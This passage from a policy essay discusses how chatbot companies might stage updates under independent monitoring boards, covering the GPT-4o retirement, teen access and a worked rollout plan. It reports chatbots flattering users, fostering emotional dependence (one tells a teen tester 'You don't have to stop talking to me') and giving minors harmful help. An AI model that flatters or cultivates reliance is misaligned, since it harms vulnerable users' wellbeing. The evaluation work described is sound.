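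A chatbot board should know which version is which. It would also have to work much faster than a medical board, which typically meets once or twice a year, because a company can update every user's chatbot in a day. For short trials, the FDA suggests building in pauses or appointing an independent monitor who can act quickly. A chatbot board could approve the stopping rule before launch and keep one member on call with the power to freeze the rollout. The full board would meet within a few days of a freeze to decide what to do next.

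A safety team inside the company could act fastest, since it already has the data and knows how the product works. But its members' pay and careers depend on people who want the launch to go ahead. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its directors the power to delay releases over safety concerns. The committee has more authority than an ordinary safety team, but directors have a duty to the company and would not meet the FDA's standard of independence. OpenAI also set up a council of outside experts on wellbeing in 2025, but it can only advise.

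A university or non-profit institute could run an independent board if several chatbot companies paid into a common fund, so that no single company could punish an unwelcome decision by withdrawing the money. The board would need its own statistician with access to the raw data, and should include someone who has lived through a mental health crisis. The psychological therapy trial described in *Improving outcomes in adult patients who self-harm* has a board with a statistician, a clinician and a service user.

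A purely advisory board works in medicine partly because a sponsor that ignored it would have to answer to ethics committees and regulators. Most chatbot companies face no comparable check before a release. The company should therefore sign a contract that binds it to any freeze the board recommends and lets the board publish any other recommendation that managers reject.

### What "stop" can mean

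Boards have options between continuing a trial unchanged and ending it. *When enough is enough* describes a trial of intravenous fluids in critically ill African children. The trial's charter let the board stop recruiting one subgroup or end one arm. A chatbot company has at least five options.

| Action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the rollout, so no new users get the version | The signal is weak or early | Current users are still exposed |
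| Roll back to the previous version | Strong evidence implicates the new version as a whole | The old version may have faults too |
| Remove one feature, such as memory | The evidence points to that feature | Something else may be the cause |
| Route distressed users to another model | The harm mainly affects people in crisis | The software will miss some of them |
| Withdraw the product | No acceptable version exists | People lose something they may depend on |

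Freezing a rollout causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so it needs the least evidence. But it does little for people who already have the new version, and a company that freezes at 50 per cent may leave half a billion people exposed while it investigates. The freeze should have a deadline, after which the company rolls back the new version unless the board is satisfied.

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some conversations to a different model. Its head of ChatGPT confirmed that this could happen when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Routing makes sense if the second model is better at handling a crisis. But someone who has just admitted to feeling suicidal may take a sudden change of tone as a rejection. False alarms would also switch many people who are not in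 crisis to the second model. The company should tell users about the switch and test the routing on a small group first, as it would any other change.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt people who rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days after protests. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

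It isn't clear whether safety played a part in the decision. The AI-written summary in the OECD monitor attributes the retirement to the eight lawsuits over GPT-4o, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention them.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest, in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13 per cent a practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. One person wrote of the chatbot they called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". For some users, another model could not replace it, even in the same app. Replika users had reacted similarly in 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay and some described the change as their companion's death.

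The protest continued after the final retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. Of the posts that made a demand, 12 per cent asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement.

The posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many or how badly. Lai studied posts from only 381 accounts and Wu from 6,270, and people write differently for an audience. Neither researcher followed up with users to find out whether anyone became ill. GPT-4o may also have been harming some of the people who missed it most. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself, because it can lead them to oppose the model's removal. If so, a loud protest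 gives a company good reason to withdraw a model carefully but little reason to keep it.

### Tapering

Doctors face the same problem with some drugs. People who have taken antidepressants for months can become dizzy, anxious or irritable if they stop suddenly, and people who suddenly stop taking benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can have seizures. So doctors usually reduce the dose in steps. But if the drug is causing a dangerous reaction, they may stop it at once and treat the withdrawal symptoms separately.

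A chatbot company should withdraw a harmful model gradually if doing so prevents more harm than the model causes in the meantime. Suppose a million people are attached to a model, and it seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each month. Withdrawing it overnight would seriously harm 1 in 10,000, and two months' notice would halve that. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Overnight withdrawal would harm 100 people, while giving notice would harm 70, with 20 harmed by continued use and 50 by the withdrawal, so the company should give notice. If the model harmed 1 in 10,000 each month, giving notice would harm 250 people, and the company should withdraw it at once.

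OpenAI did something like tapering for its paying users, who could still choose GPT-4o for about six months after it stopped being the default. Free users had no such period. Business and university customers get gentler treatment. They can keep some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have nobody else has at least as strong a claim to a transition as an office that needs to update its software.

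A company could offer the old and new models side by side for two months, help people carry over their saved memories, and gradually shorten the time they can spend with the old model. It could also tell them exactly when access will end and offer human support to those who seem to be struggling. Another reason to find harm early is that attachment takes time to form, so these steps matter much less for a version that has been live for only a few days, like the one OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

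Researchers could test tapering as they would any other treatment. *To continue or not to continue?* describes a trial comparing patients who continue antipsychotic drugs after a first episode of psychosis with patients who reduce or stop them. Under the trial's stopping rule, researchers check the results early, after one and three years, in case either group is doing markedly worse. A chatbot company retiring a popular model could randomly give some users two weeks' notice and others two months', then compare crisis flags and follow-up surveys between the groups. It would need to be ready to restore access if the group with shorter notice did much worse.

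## When to let vulnerable users in

A company that releases a chatbot in stages has three broad options for when to give access to children, people with psychosis and others at higher risk.

| Policy | Example: a company adds long-term memory | What the policy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Late admission | Only healthy adults get the memory until a trial shows it is safe for them | Keeping everyone else out |
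| Early admission | 200 teenagers get it in the first stage, and clinicians read their conversations | Supervision that works |
| Separate version | Teenagers get a version that forgets each conversation | Knowing which users are teenagers |

The best choice depends partly on what people would use instead. A teenager who doesn't get an update still has the old version, while one who can't use the chatbot at all may turn to a rival product or to nobody. Holding back an update can also be riskier than releasing it. In 2025, for example, one OpenAI update greatly improved ChatGPT's scores on difficult mental health conversations. Letting vulnerable users in late would have left the people who most needed better replies with the old version.

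### The case for late admission

The argument for making vulnerable users wait has three premises:

1. They are more likely than other people to be harmed.
2. They are less able to consent to the risk.
3. Tests on other people will show whether the chatbot is safe for them.

In November 2025, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy tools until these had proved safe and effective in adults, according to the FDA's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

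Vulnerable users are by definition more easily harmed, but how vulnerable they are depends on the product. The pediatrician Jenny Radesky argues that teenagers may be especially sensitive to a chatbot that talks as if it has feelings, because feeling understood is so rewarding at that age. That is a reason to keep a 14-year-old away from a chatbot that acts like a warm companion, but not to withhold help with algebra.

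Research ethics has dealt with consent by vulnerable people for decades. US rules for federally funded research on children generally require a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. If a study offers the child no direct benefit, the rules normally allow at most a slight increase over the risks of everyday life. Adults with a mental illness can usually consent for themselves if they understand the study, so a diagnosis alone is a poor reason to exclude them. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study of 1995, about half of hospital patients with schizophrenia and about three quarters of those with depression did adequately on every test of decision-making.

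These rules allow the research but require extra safeguards because consent is weak. Weak consent can even be a reason not to delay admitting vulnerable users. If a company keeps teenagers out of its trial and then releases the chatbot to everyone, teenagers will use it without a parent's permission or a clinician's supervision, and nobody will record what happens to them.

The third premise is the weakest. In the 1950s doctors gave newborn babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which older patients usually tolerated, and some of the babies died because their livers could not clear it. A trial of antidepressants in middle-aged adults would also have misled doctors about the risk of suicidal thoughts in teenagers. If a chatbot harms adults, that is a good reason to keep it from children, but a lack of harm to adults is a much weaker reason to give it to them.

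Abrams's position is still a sensible starting point for a new therapy chatbot, because children aren't using it yet and its maker can withhold it. Adult trials would catch the faults that affect everyone. But they should not be the only evidence, and the FDA's committee also wanted large trials in young people. The EU generally requires drug companies to propose a plan for studying children at about the time they finish the first adult trials. A chatbot company could do the same, so that research on teenagers starts before millions of them have the product.

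### The case for early admission

Excluding vulnerable people from a test leaves the company with no evidence about those most likely to be harmed. In the 1960s the pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans", because drug companies tested medicines on adults and doctors then had to guess the doses for children. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, calls for researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them.

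Letting vulnerable users in produces evidence only if someone collects it. Teenagers had been using ChatGPT for years before OpenAI published its first report on their use of it, in October 2026.

Another argument is that vulnerable people will use chatbots anyway. In a Pew survey, 64 per cent of American teenagers said they used chatbots and 59 per cent said they used ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that Pew questioned 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025. This is a good reason to study teenagers who use the current version, but not to give them a new feature, because nobody is using that yet.

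Delay can also hurt people who have no other help. Suppose a million teenagers would use a chatbot that helps 10 in 1,000 of them each year and seriously harms 2 in 1,000. Delaying it by a year would deny help to 10,000 teenagers and spare 2,000 from serious harm. If it helped only 1 in 1,000, the same delay would deny help to 1,000 and still spare 2,000. Nobody knows the real figures for teenagers, and finding out would require a trial with them.

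The FDA's committee accepted that many young people can't get care, but worried that autonomous tools would go mainly to the underserved while other young people saw clinicians. A shortage of therapists is therefore a good reason to start trials with teenagers sooner, but not to lower the standard of evidence, which would give the least tested care to the people with the fewest alternatives.

All three arguments support small, supervised studies much better than they support early access for everyone.

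### Whether a company can keep people out

Admitting vulnerable users later works only if the company can identify them. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced OpenAI's age-estimating software in January. The software uses a user's stated age, active hours and how long the account has existed. When the age estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections.

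Adults whom the software misclassifies as teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, which Persona, an outside company, checks. The announcement gives no error rates, and OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says only that the method is not perfect.

Users will mostly correct age estimates that wrongly place adults in the teen version, because those adults will notice the restrictions and have a reason to complain. A 15-year-old in the adult version usually has no reason to complain. OpenAI also stops estimating age once Persona has confirmed that a user is an adult, so a boy who borrows his older sister's verified account could stay in the adult version indefinitely.

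Fowler (2026), who writes for the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the Institute's testers checked whether ChatGPT would recognize that a user was a teenager. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT did not move the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13.

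If the accounts were new, the software had little history to estimate age from. But a teenager who lies about their age at sign-up also starts with a new account. OpenAI could switch an account to the under-18 version whenever its user plainly states an age under 18. Some of those users would be adults, such as novelists or parents typing for a child, but they could prove their age and switch back.

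A crisis is harder to screen for than age, because users don't declare one at sign-up. If software detects that a user has become suicidal during a conversation, excluding that user means ending the conversation just when they most need a reply. At that point, the company can only change how the chatbot responds and whom it alerts.

People who know they are at risk could make some choices in advance. In psychiatry, patients can write an advance directive while they are well that says how they want to be treated if they become ill. A man with bipolar disorder could ask a chatbot to question his grand plans, suggest sleep after midnight and contact his brother if he seems manic. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature already does something like this last step for self-harm. Planning ahead would not have helped the 38-year-old woman who became manic without any psychiatric history.

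Companies can't reliably keep vulnerable people out of a general release, so in practice a policy of admitting them late often means testing a chatbot on healthy adults and then giving it to everyone. It would be safer to test the chatbot on healthy adults for obvious faults, then study consenting vulnerable users under close supervision, and only then release it generally.

### How ChatGPT for Teens works

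OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. They clearly needed better protection. In 2025, a watchdog group had found that ChatGPT would tell 13-year-olds how to get drunk or hide an eating disorder, and would write them a suicide letter addressed to their parents (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version that the company launched on 18 August. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds them to take breaks and guides them through homework. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder.

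The teen version runs on the main model, so an update to that model could weaken the teen protections even if OpenAI changed nothing in the teen settings. OpenAI therefore needs to retest the teen version after each update.

OpenAI could have used the gradual rollout for research by choosing at random which teenage accounts got the features first and comparing them with the accounts still waiting. It could have asked consenting teenagers and parents in both groups about sleep, self-harm and contact with friends.

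### The before-and-after test

The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online. The Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts again.

Some results were good. After the launch, ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that replies in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance.

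Other results were worse. When clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of replies before the launch and 23 per cent afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. The Institute's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. This must use a broader definition of a referral, because 77 per cent of these later replies named no hotline. ChatGPT also fell below the Institute's 95 per cent standard on three of the five harms it considers most severe.

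Neither 10-point fall is likely to be due to chance alone if the Institute had at least 180 independent replies of each kind in each round. It may well have had enough, since it used more than 4,000 prompts in all, but near-identical prompts provide less evidence than varied ones.

It is less clear whether the teen features caused the falls, because the two rounds took place weeks apart and OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in between. Testing accounts with and without the features in the same week, during the rollout, would have been a fairer comparison.

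The Institute also found that ChatGPT still talked to teenagers like a friend. When a tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to the chatbot too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI had said that the teen version should not encourage emotional dependence.

### The missing parental alerts

The testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. On one, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about having cut herself and wanting to cut deeper. On another, a tester wrote about needing a plan to end it. None of the new accounts triggered a parental alert, even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

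OpenAI replied that the test did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work. It said that linking the accounts and activating alerts can take hours, for reasons of security and scale, so most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were on. The Institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, includes both statements.

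OpenAI's objection weakens the evidence, but some of it still stands. If 13 accounts had working alerts and none sent one, the true rate at which such accounts would send an alert is probably below 21 per cent. If only five accounts had been linked for long enough, the rate could be as high as 45 per cent, which would still mean that alerts failed more often than they worked.

The delay is also a fault because a mother who links the accounts on the evening she finds cuts on her daughter's arm will assume the alerts are working that night. According to Fowler, OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests.

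OpenAI may have good reason to wait for several signs before alerting parents, because alerting them after every dark remark would produce many false alarms. But a system that needs weeks of history will miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, and parents should know that before they rely on it.

Some of the Institute's funders make products that it rates, although the Institute says it has full control over its findings. Money from a company might make a tester more lenient towards that company's products or harsher towards its rivals'. Common Sense Media's campaigning could also make it more inclined to find danger. Publishing the prompts and replies, except any that would be dangerous to share, would let others check the scores.

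### Whether to make ChatGPT adults-only

The Institute wants OpenAI to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT until its protections work. OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access with built-in safeguards.

Age prediction failed in the Institute's own tests, which counts against its proposal. Suppose 40 per cent of teenagers would get around a ban by registering as adults and the rest would stop using chatbots, and that the adult version seriously harms 10 in every 1,000 teenagers who use it each year. A ban would then leave 4 in every 1,000 teenagers harmed, so it would reduce harm only if the teen version removed less than 60 per cent of the risk.

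Stricter age checks would make a ban more effective, and Fowler suggests them as one option. They would also require many adults to show a selfie or an identity document, and some teenagers would move to other chatbots with weaker protections.

### OpenAI's first usage figures

OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use on 7 October, the same day as the Institute's assessment, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, which also introduced new study tools. According to Geo News, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break.

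The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but not about heavy users. If 59 per cent of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 use ChatGPT, 2 per cent of those users is about 250,000 people. The report doesn't specify whether the 2 per cent refers to a day, a month or some other period, which greatly affects how worrying it is. The figures also can't include teenagers whom OpenAI has mistaken for adults.

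OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. Many would have stopped anyway, so the company needs to compare these conversations with similar ones that had no reminder. It added that users of the teen version sent more messages about education. If OpenAI was comparing use before and after the August launch, the start of the American school year could explain the rise.

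### What the test can't show about harm

The Institute's testers wrote ChatGPT messages that should have triggered its protections, and some of the protections failed. The test is good evidence about the product but much weaker evidence about how many teenagers it harms, because the testers only posed as teenagers and nobody's health was at stake.

To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often real teenagers write such messages, how often ChatGPT responds poorly and what happens next. A missing hotline number might make no difference to a girl who follows the chatbot's advice to find a trusted adult and wakes her father, but it might matter a great deal to a boy who is afraid of his father. The test scores both cases the same way, counting the missing number as a fault and the advice as an improvement.

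Short conversations also can't show whether a teenager gradually comes to rely on ChatGPT and sees friends less. OpenAI could study this with families who agree to take part, including those with teenagers who use the chatbot heavily or have harmed themselves. It could randomly assign half the teenagers a version that talks less like a friend, keep the crisis protections the same for everyone, and ask teenagers and parents about the teenagers' sleep, friendships and self-harm over six months.

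## A worked rollout plan for one chatbot update

This plan is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has a billion adult users. Its maker wants to give it a warmer tone and let it draw on two years of a user's past conversations instead of two months. Users would probably like both changes, but both could make them more emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

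The first table sets out who gets the update at each stage and what the company could learn.

| Stage | Who gets the update | Weeks | What the company measures | Smallest harm rate it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody; simulated users hold 1,000 long conversations | 2 | Clinicians' ratings of flattery, missed crises and support for delusions | None, because no real person takes part |
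| Supervised pilot | 300 consenting adults | 4 | Clinicians read every conversation and interview each person weekly | 1 in 100 |
| Eight-week trial | 30,000 volunteers, while another 30,000 keep the old version | 9, including analysis | Reliance, loneliness, sleep, relatives' reports, hospital records | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 million users chosen at random, with the rest as a concurrent control group | 4 | Crisis flags, flattery scores, reports from users and families | 1 in 3.3 million |
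| 10% | 100 million users | 3 | The same, plus demand on crisis lines | 1 in 33 million |
| General release | Everyone except a random 1% | At least 52 | The same, plus surveys of both groups after 3, 6 and 12 months | 1 in 330 million |

The second table lists what would stop the rollout. "The board" means an independent monitoring board, and the company has signed a contract to obey any freeze it orders.

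| Stage | Stopping condition | Who decides | What happens to users after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | More dangerous replies than the current version, or flattery above a fixed limit | Lead clinician | Nobody has the update |
| Supervised pilot | One serious event to which the chatbot may have contributed | Clinician on duty freezes; board decides whether to resume | Old version the same day, and a call from a clinician |
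| Eight-week trial | Too many serious events, or a rise of over 1 percentage point in reliance that the results can't rule out | Board | Old version after two weeks' notice, or at once if the danger is acute |
| 1% | A serious outcome crosses the threshold at a weekly check | On-call board member freezes; full board meets within days | Nobody new gets the update; rollback within a week unless the board clears it |
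| 10% | The same, or a surge in calls to crisis lines about the chatbot | The same | The same, with human support for heavy users |
| General release | More reliance or serious events than in the holdback, or a cluster of similar reports | Board, or a regulator with the power to act | Removal of the feature at fault, with two months' notice unless waiting would do more harm |

The pilot starts with 200 people who have no history of serious mental illness. Two weeks later, if nothing has gone wrong, it admits 100 more people who have had psychosis, mania or a suicidal crisis. If reading each person's conversations takes ten minutes a day, the pilot needs nine or ten full-time clinicians, which a large company can easily afford.

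The company loads the volunteers' old conversations at the start of the eight-week trial, because otherwise the longer memory would contain nothing extra. One further group of 5,000 gets only the warmer tone and another 5,000 get only the longer memory, so that if something goes wrong, the company can tell which change to remove.

Teenagers keep the old version until a separate study with consenting families has finished. This follows Garcia and colleagues' rule that each new group needs its own evaluation. Some teenagers will get the update anyway, because the company will mistake them for adults.

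At the harm rates in the first table, each stage would probably include at least one case. The company can rely on these rates only if it hears about every case. If it hears about one in ten, the 1 per cent stage can reveal only harms that affect at least 1 user in 330,000. One case is also weak evidence against the update if such cases are common without it. At the world average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 70 of the 10 million users in that stage would die by suicide during the four weeks, whichever version they had.

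*TherapyProbe* (2026) offers a model for the simulation. An AI acts out 12 clinically based user profiles, adapting to the quality of the chatbot's replies. The method searches for failures such as a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps affirming someone's negative thoughts without offering another view or a way to cope. Scult and colleagues describe how Grow Therapy tests its coach with a simulated client who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of a prescribed medicine.

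### A sudden rise in flattery

Suppose the update raises the share of flattering replies from 3 to 14 per cent. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a real change with almost the same effect. A candidate set of instructions for Ash, Slingshot AI's wellness chatbot, produced sycophancy in 13.8 per cent of messages, compared with 2.7 per cent for the current version. Slingshot labelled the change "Conversational brevity".

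The simulation should detect this, because fewer than 100 independent replies from each version would usually be enough. It could still miss flattery that appears only when the chatbot remembers a long history with a user. Grow Therapy had to shorten its coach's memory after the coach began siding with clients in their arguments, so half the simulated users should have two years of past conversations. If the simulation still missed the problem, clinicians in the pilot would find flattery in one reply in seven.

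Detecting a rise from 3 to 3.3 per cent would be much harder because it takes about 53,000 replies from each version, too many for clinicians to read in two weeks. The eight-week trial would produce enough replies, and software would grade them.

### Reliance that grows over two months

Suppose that after eight weeks, 10 per cent of people on the old version and 12 per cent of people on the new one are emotionally reliant on the chatbot, with most of the increase coming after the fifth week. The simulation can't show this increase, and neither can the pilot, because it is too short and has no comparison group.

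Halfway through the eight-week trial, the difference might be half a percentage point. That is about twice the typical error, which is not quite enough to stop the rollout when the board plans to look at the data twice. By the end, the difference is nearly eight times the typical error, and the board stops the rollout. The update has made about 600 volunteers reliant, compared with about 20 million people if it had been released to everyone.

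Without this trial, the company would probably miss the problem. The 1 per cent stage lasts only four weeks, and people who come back more often because they depend on the chatbot look like satisfied customers. If the reliance took six months to develop instead of two, the company would miss it at every stage before general release and would find it through the holdback surveys only after nearly everyone had the update.

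### A rare suicide linked to long use

Suppose the update causes one extra suicide a year for every 2 million users, and only after months of heavy use. It would then cause about 500 deaths a year after general release, and no earlier stage lasts long enough for anyone to detect the effect.

Comparing everyone else with the holdback would not reveal it either, even if the company learned of every death. At the world average rate, about 900 people in the holdback would die by suicide in a year. Because that number varies by chance, the update would have to raise the suicide rate by about 9 per cent for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. A 9 per cent rise would mean more than 8,000 extra deaths a year, while 500 extra deaths would be a rise of about 0.6 per cent.

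A larger holdback among heavy users might help. Suppose all 500 deaths were among the 1 per cent of people who used the chatbot most before the update, and these people otherwise had an average suicide rate. If the company held back 5 per cent of them, it would expect 45 suicides in a year among those held back, against 70 among an equal number of heavy users with the update. It would probably detect this difference if it could link nearly all of these people to death records, but many would refuse to be linked, so in practice it might miss the difference.

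The company is more likely to learn of the problem from families. If one death in ten led to a report, it would receive about one report a week. Reviewers might notice that in several transcripts the chatbot stopped suggesting help after hundreds of messages. They could fix that without knowing how many people had died because of it.

### What companies publish

OpenAI checks a new model with automated tests, hands-on testing by staff and safety tests, then A/B tests it on a small number of users. Since October 2025, the safety tests have covered emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania.

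OpenAI launched a warmer model in November 2025 even though tests suggested a small regression. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the previous version on difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The A/B test also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence, because bad replies are rare and the tests are fairly small. OpenAI said it would investigate and kept measuring. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) calls the model "warmer" and announces a rollout to everyone, beginning with paying users.

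Under the illustrative plan, that result would have stopped the rollout unless further data ruled out a meaningful rise in reliance. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if GPT-5.1 Instant is compared with the August version, which did worse on the same measures. But the people who received the update already had the better October version.

The closest real counterpart to the illustrative update is GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI launched on 5 May 2026 with what it called a "warmer, more natural tone". It was due to reach all users within two days, according to ForkLog (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) adds that the model made better use of past conversations. This improvement went first to Plus and Pro subscribers, and from 9 June to users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. Free users got a version that drew on fewer past conversations.

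For five weeks, some ChatGPT users had the stronger memory while many did not. But paying users probably use ChatGPT differently from free users, so, as with the teen features, a fair comparison would have required OpenAI to choose at random who got the update first.

OpenAI has stricter procedures for other dangers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI currently estimates three kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release.

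OpenAI at first withheld GPT-6 Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, even from most of its own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass tests that could block its use, and then its deployment was restricted for a period. OpenAI can therefore run a staged rollout with stopping points when it considers a risk serious enough. The system card also reports better scores on emotional reliance among under-18s, though only on difficult test cases.

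Slingshot AI works faster and involves clinicians earlier. AI agents study Ash's recent conversations and write new instructions for it, and clinical experts review each set before any user sees it. The company then tests one to three candidates against the current version for about 48 hours. It adopts the one that brings the most people back the next day, as long as safety violations and sycophancy have not got worse. The sycophancy check blocked a candidate called "Conversational brevity". The company also monitors safety during the test and rolls back automatically if crisis handling gets worse.

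Zhu and colleagues estimated that next-day return rose by 13.2 per cent over eight rounds, after correcting for the tendency to pick lucky winners. Without the correction, the estimate was 29.4 per cent. Only two of the rounds were convincing on their own.

Slingshot has no lasting holdback because its policy forbids keeping people on instructions that Slingshot strongly believes are worse. This is a weak reason, since most of its evidence against the old instructions is that fewer people using them came back the next day. Zhu and colleagues defend that measure by noting that Ash users who engage more also tend to improve more on a depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app. The researchers acknowledge that the outcomes they care about most take too long to measure for each change, which is a good argument for a lasting holdback.

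Grow Therapy had licensed therapists test its coach, then ran a pilot with therapy clients. New versions must pass the simulated conversations before an A/B test that compares quality, safety and outcomes such as clients' progress towards their goals. Scult and colleagues give no group sizes, test lengths or levels of harm that would stop a release, so another company could not copy the protocol exactly.

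The two mental health companies have clinicians review the chatbot before any user is exposed to it, and Grow Therapy's clients also have a therapist who can switch the coach off. OpenAI publishes more test scores, but Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complains that the company gives almost no detail about what the tests contain. None of the three companies describes following users for several weeks before a general release.

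### The cost in weeks

The illustrative plan takes 22 weeks to reach general release, but companies update their chatbots much more often than every 22 weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every ten weeks. It changed GPT-5.5 Instant's writing style again about three weeks after launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*.

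The pace of model releases has not slowed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list six new or updated models between 22 September and 26 October 2026, three of them only for ChatGPT's work and coding tools. GPT-6 began rolling out to paying users of ordinary chat on 7 October and to free users the next day.

If a company finished a major update every ten weeks, two more would be ready before the first reached everyone. The company would do better to keep releasing unrelated improvements to both groups of volunteers during the eight-week trial than to combine its updates into two large releases a year, because a fault in one update would then delay the others.

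Whether 22 weeks is too long depends on what people lose by waiting. Waiting five months for a warmer tone is a small loss, and the plan could spare about 20 million people from becoming reliant on the chatbot. An update that helps suicidal users reach a crisis line needs a faster plan.

### Lighter plans for smaller changes

A company could match the plan to the change, for example like this:

| Change | Stages | Time before general release |
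|---|---|---|
| Warmer tone, longer memory or a new group of users | All | 22 weeks |
| New model that should behave like the old one | Simulation, 1% and 10%, with shorter live stages | 5 weeks |
| Fix for a known danger | A few days of simulation, then 1% for a week | Under 2 weeks |
| Page layout or a bug fix | Automated tests and a brief 1% stage | Days |

It is hard to know which row a change belongs in. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". "Conversational brevity" sounds like a style change, so a company that judged changes by their names would have given it one of the lighter plans.

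Version numbers are no better as a guide. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 without giving it a new number, and the model's score on difficult conversations about emotional reliance rose from 51 to 98 per cent. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* points out that this update changed the handling of sensitive conversations much more than the move to GPT-5.1 did. It also raises the concern that OpenAI could avoid publishing safety results by labelling an update with a date instead of a new number.

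The company should therefore run every change, however trivial, through the same simulated conversations. If flattery, warmth or crisis referrals shift by more than chance would explain, the change goes through the full plan. The company should compare each new version with the last one that completed the full plan, so that small shifts can't add up unnoticed.

This would still miss any behaviour that the simulated conversations don't test for, as OpenAI's own tests did in April 2025. To find out how often that happens, the company could put a random one in ten of its "small" changes through the eight-week trial anyway. If it made 50 such changes a year, it would run five extra trials, and a single bad result would be reason enough to tighten the rules for all "small" changes.
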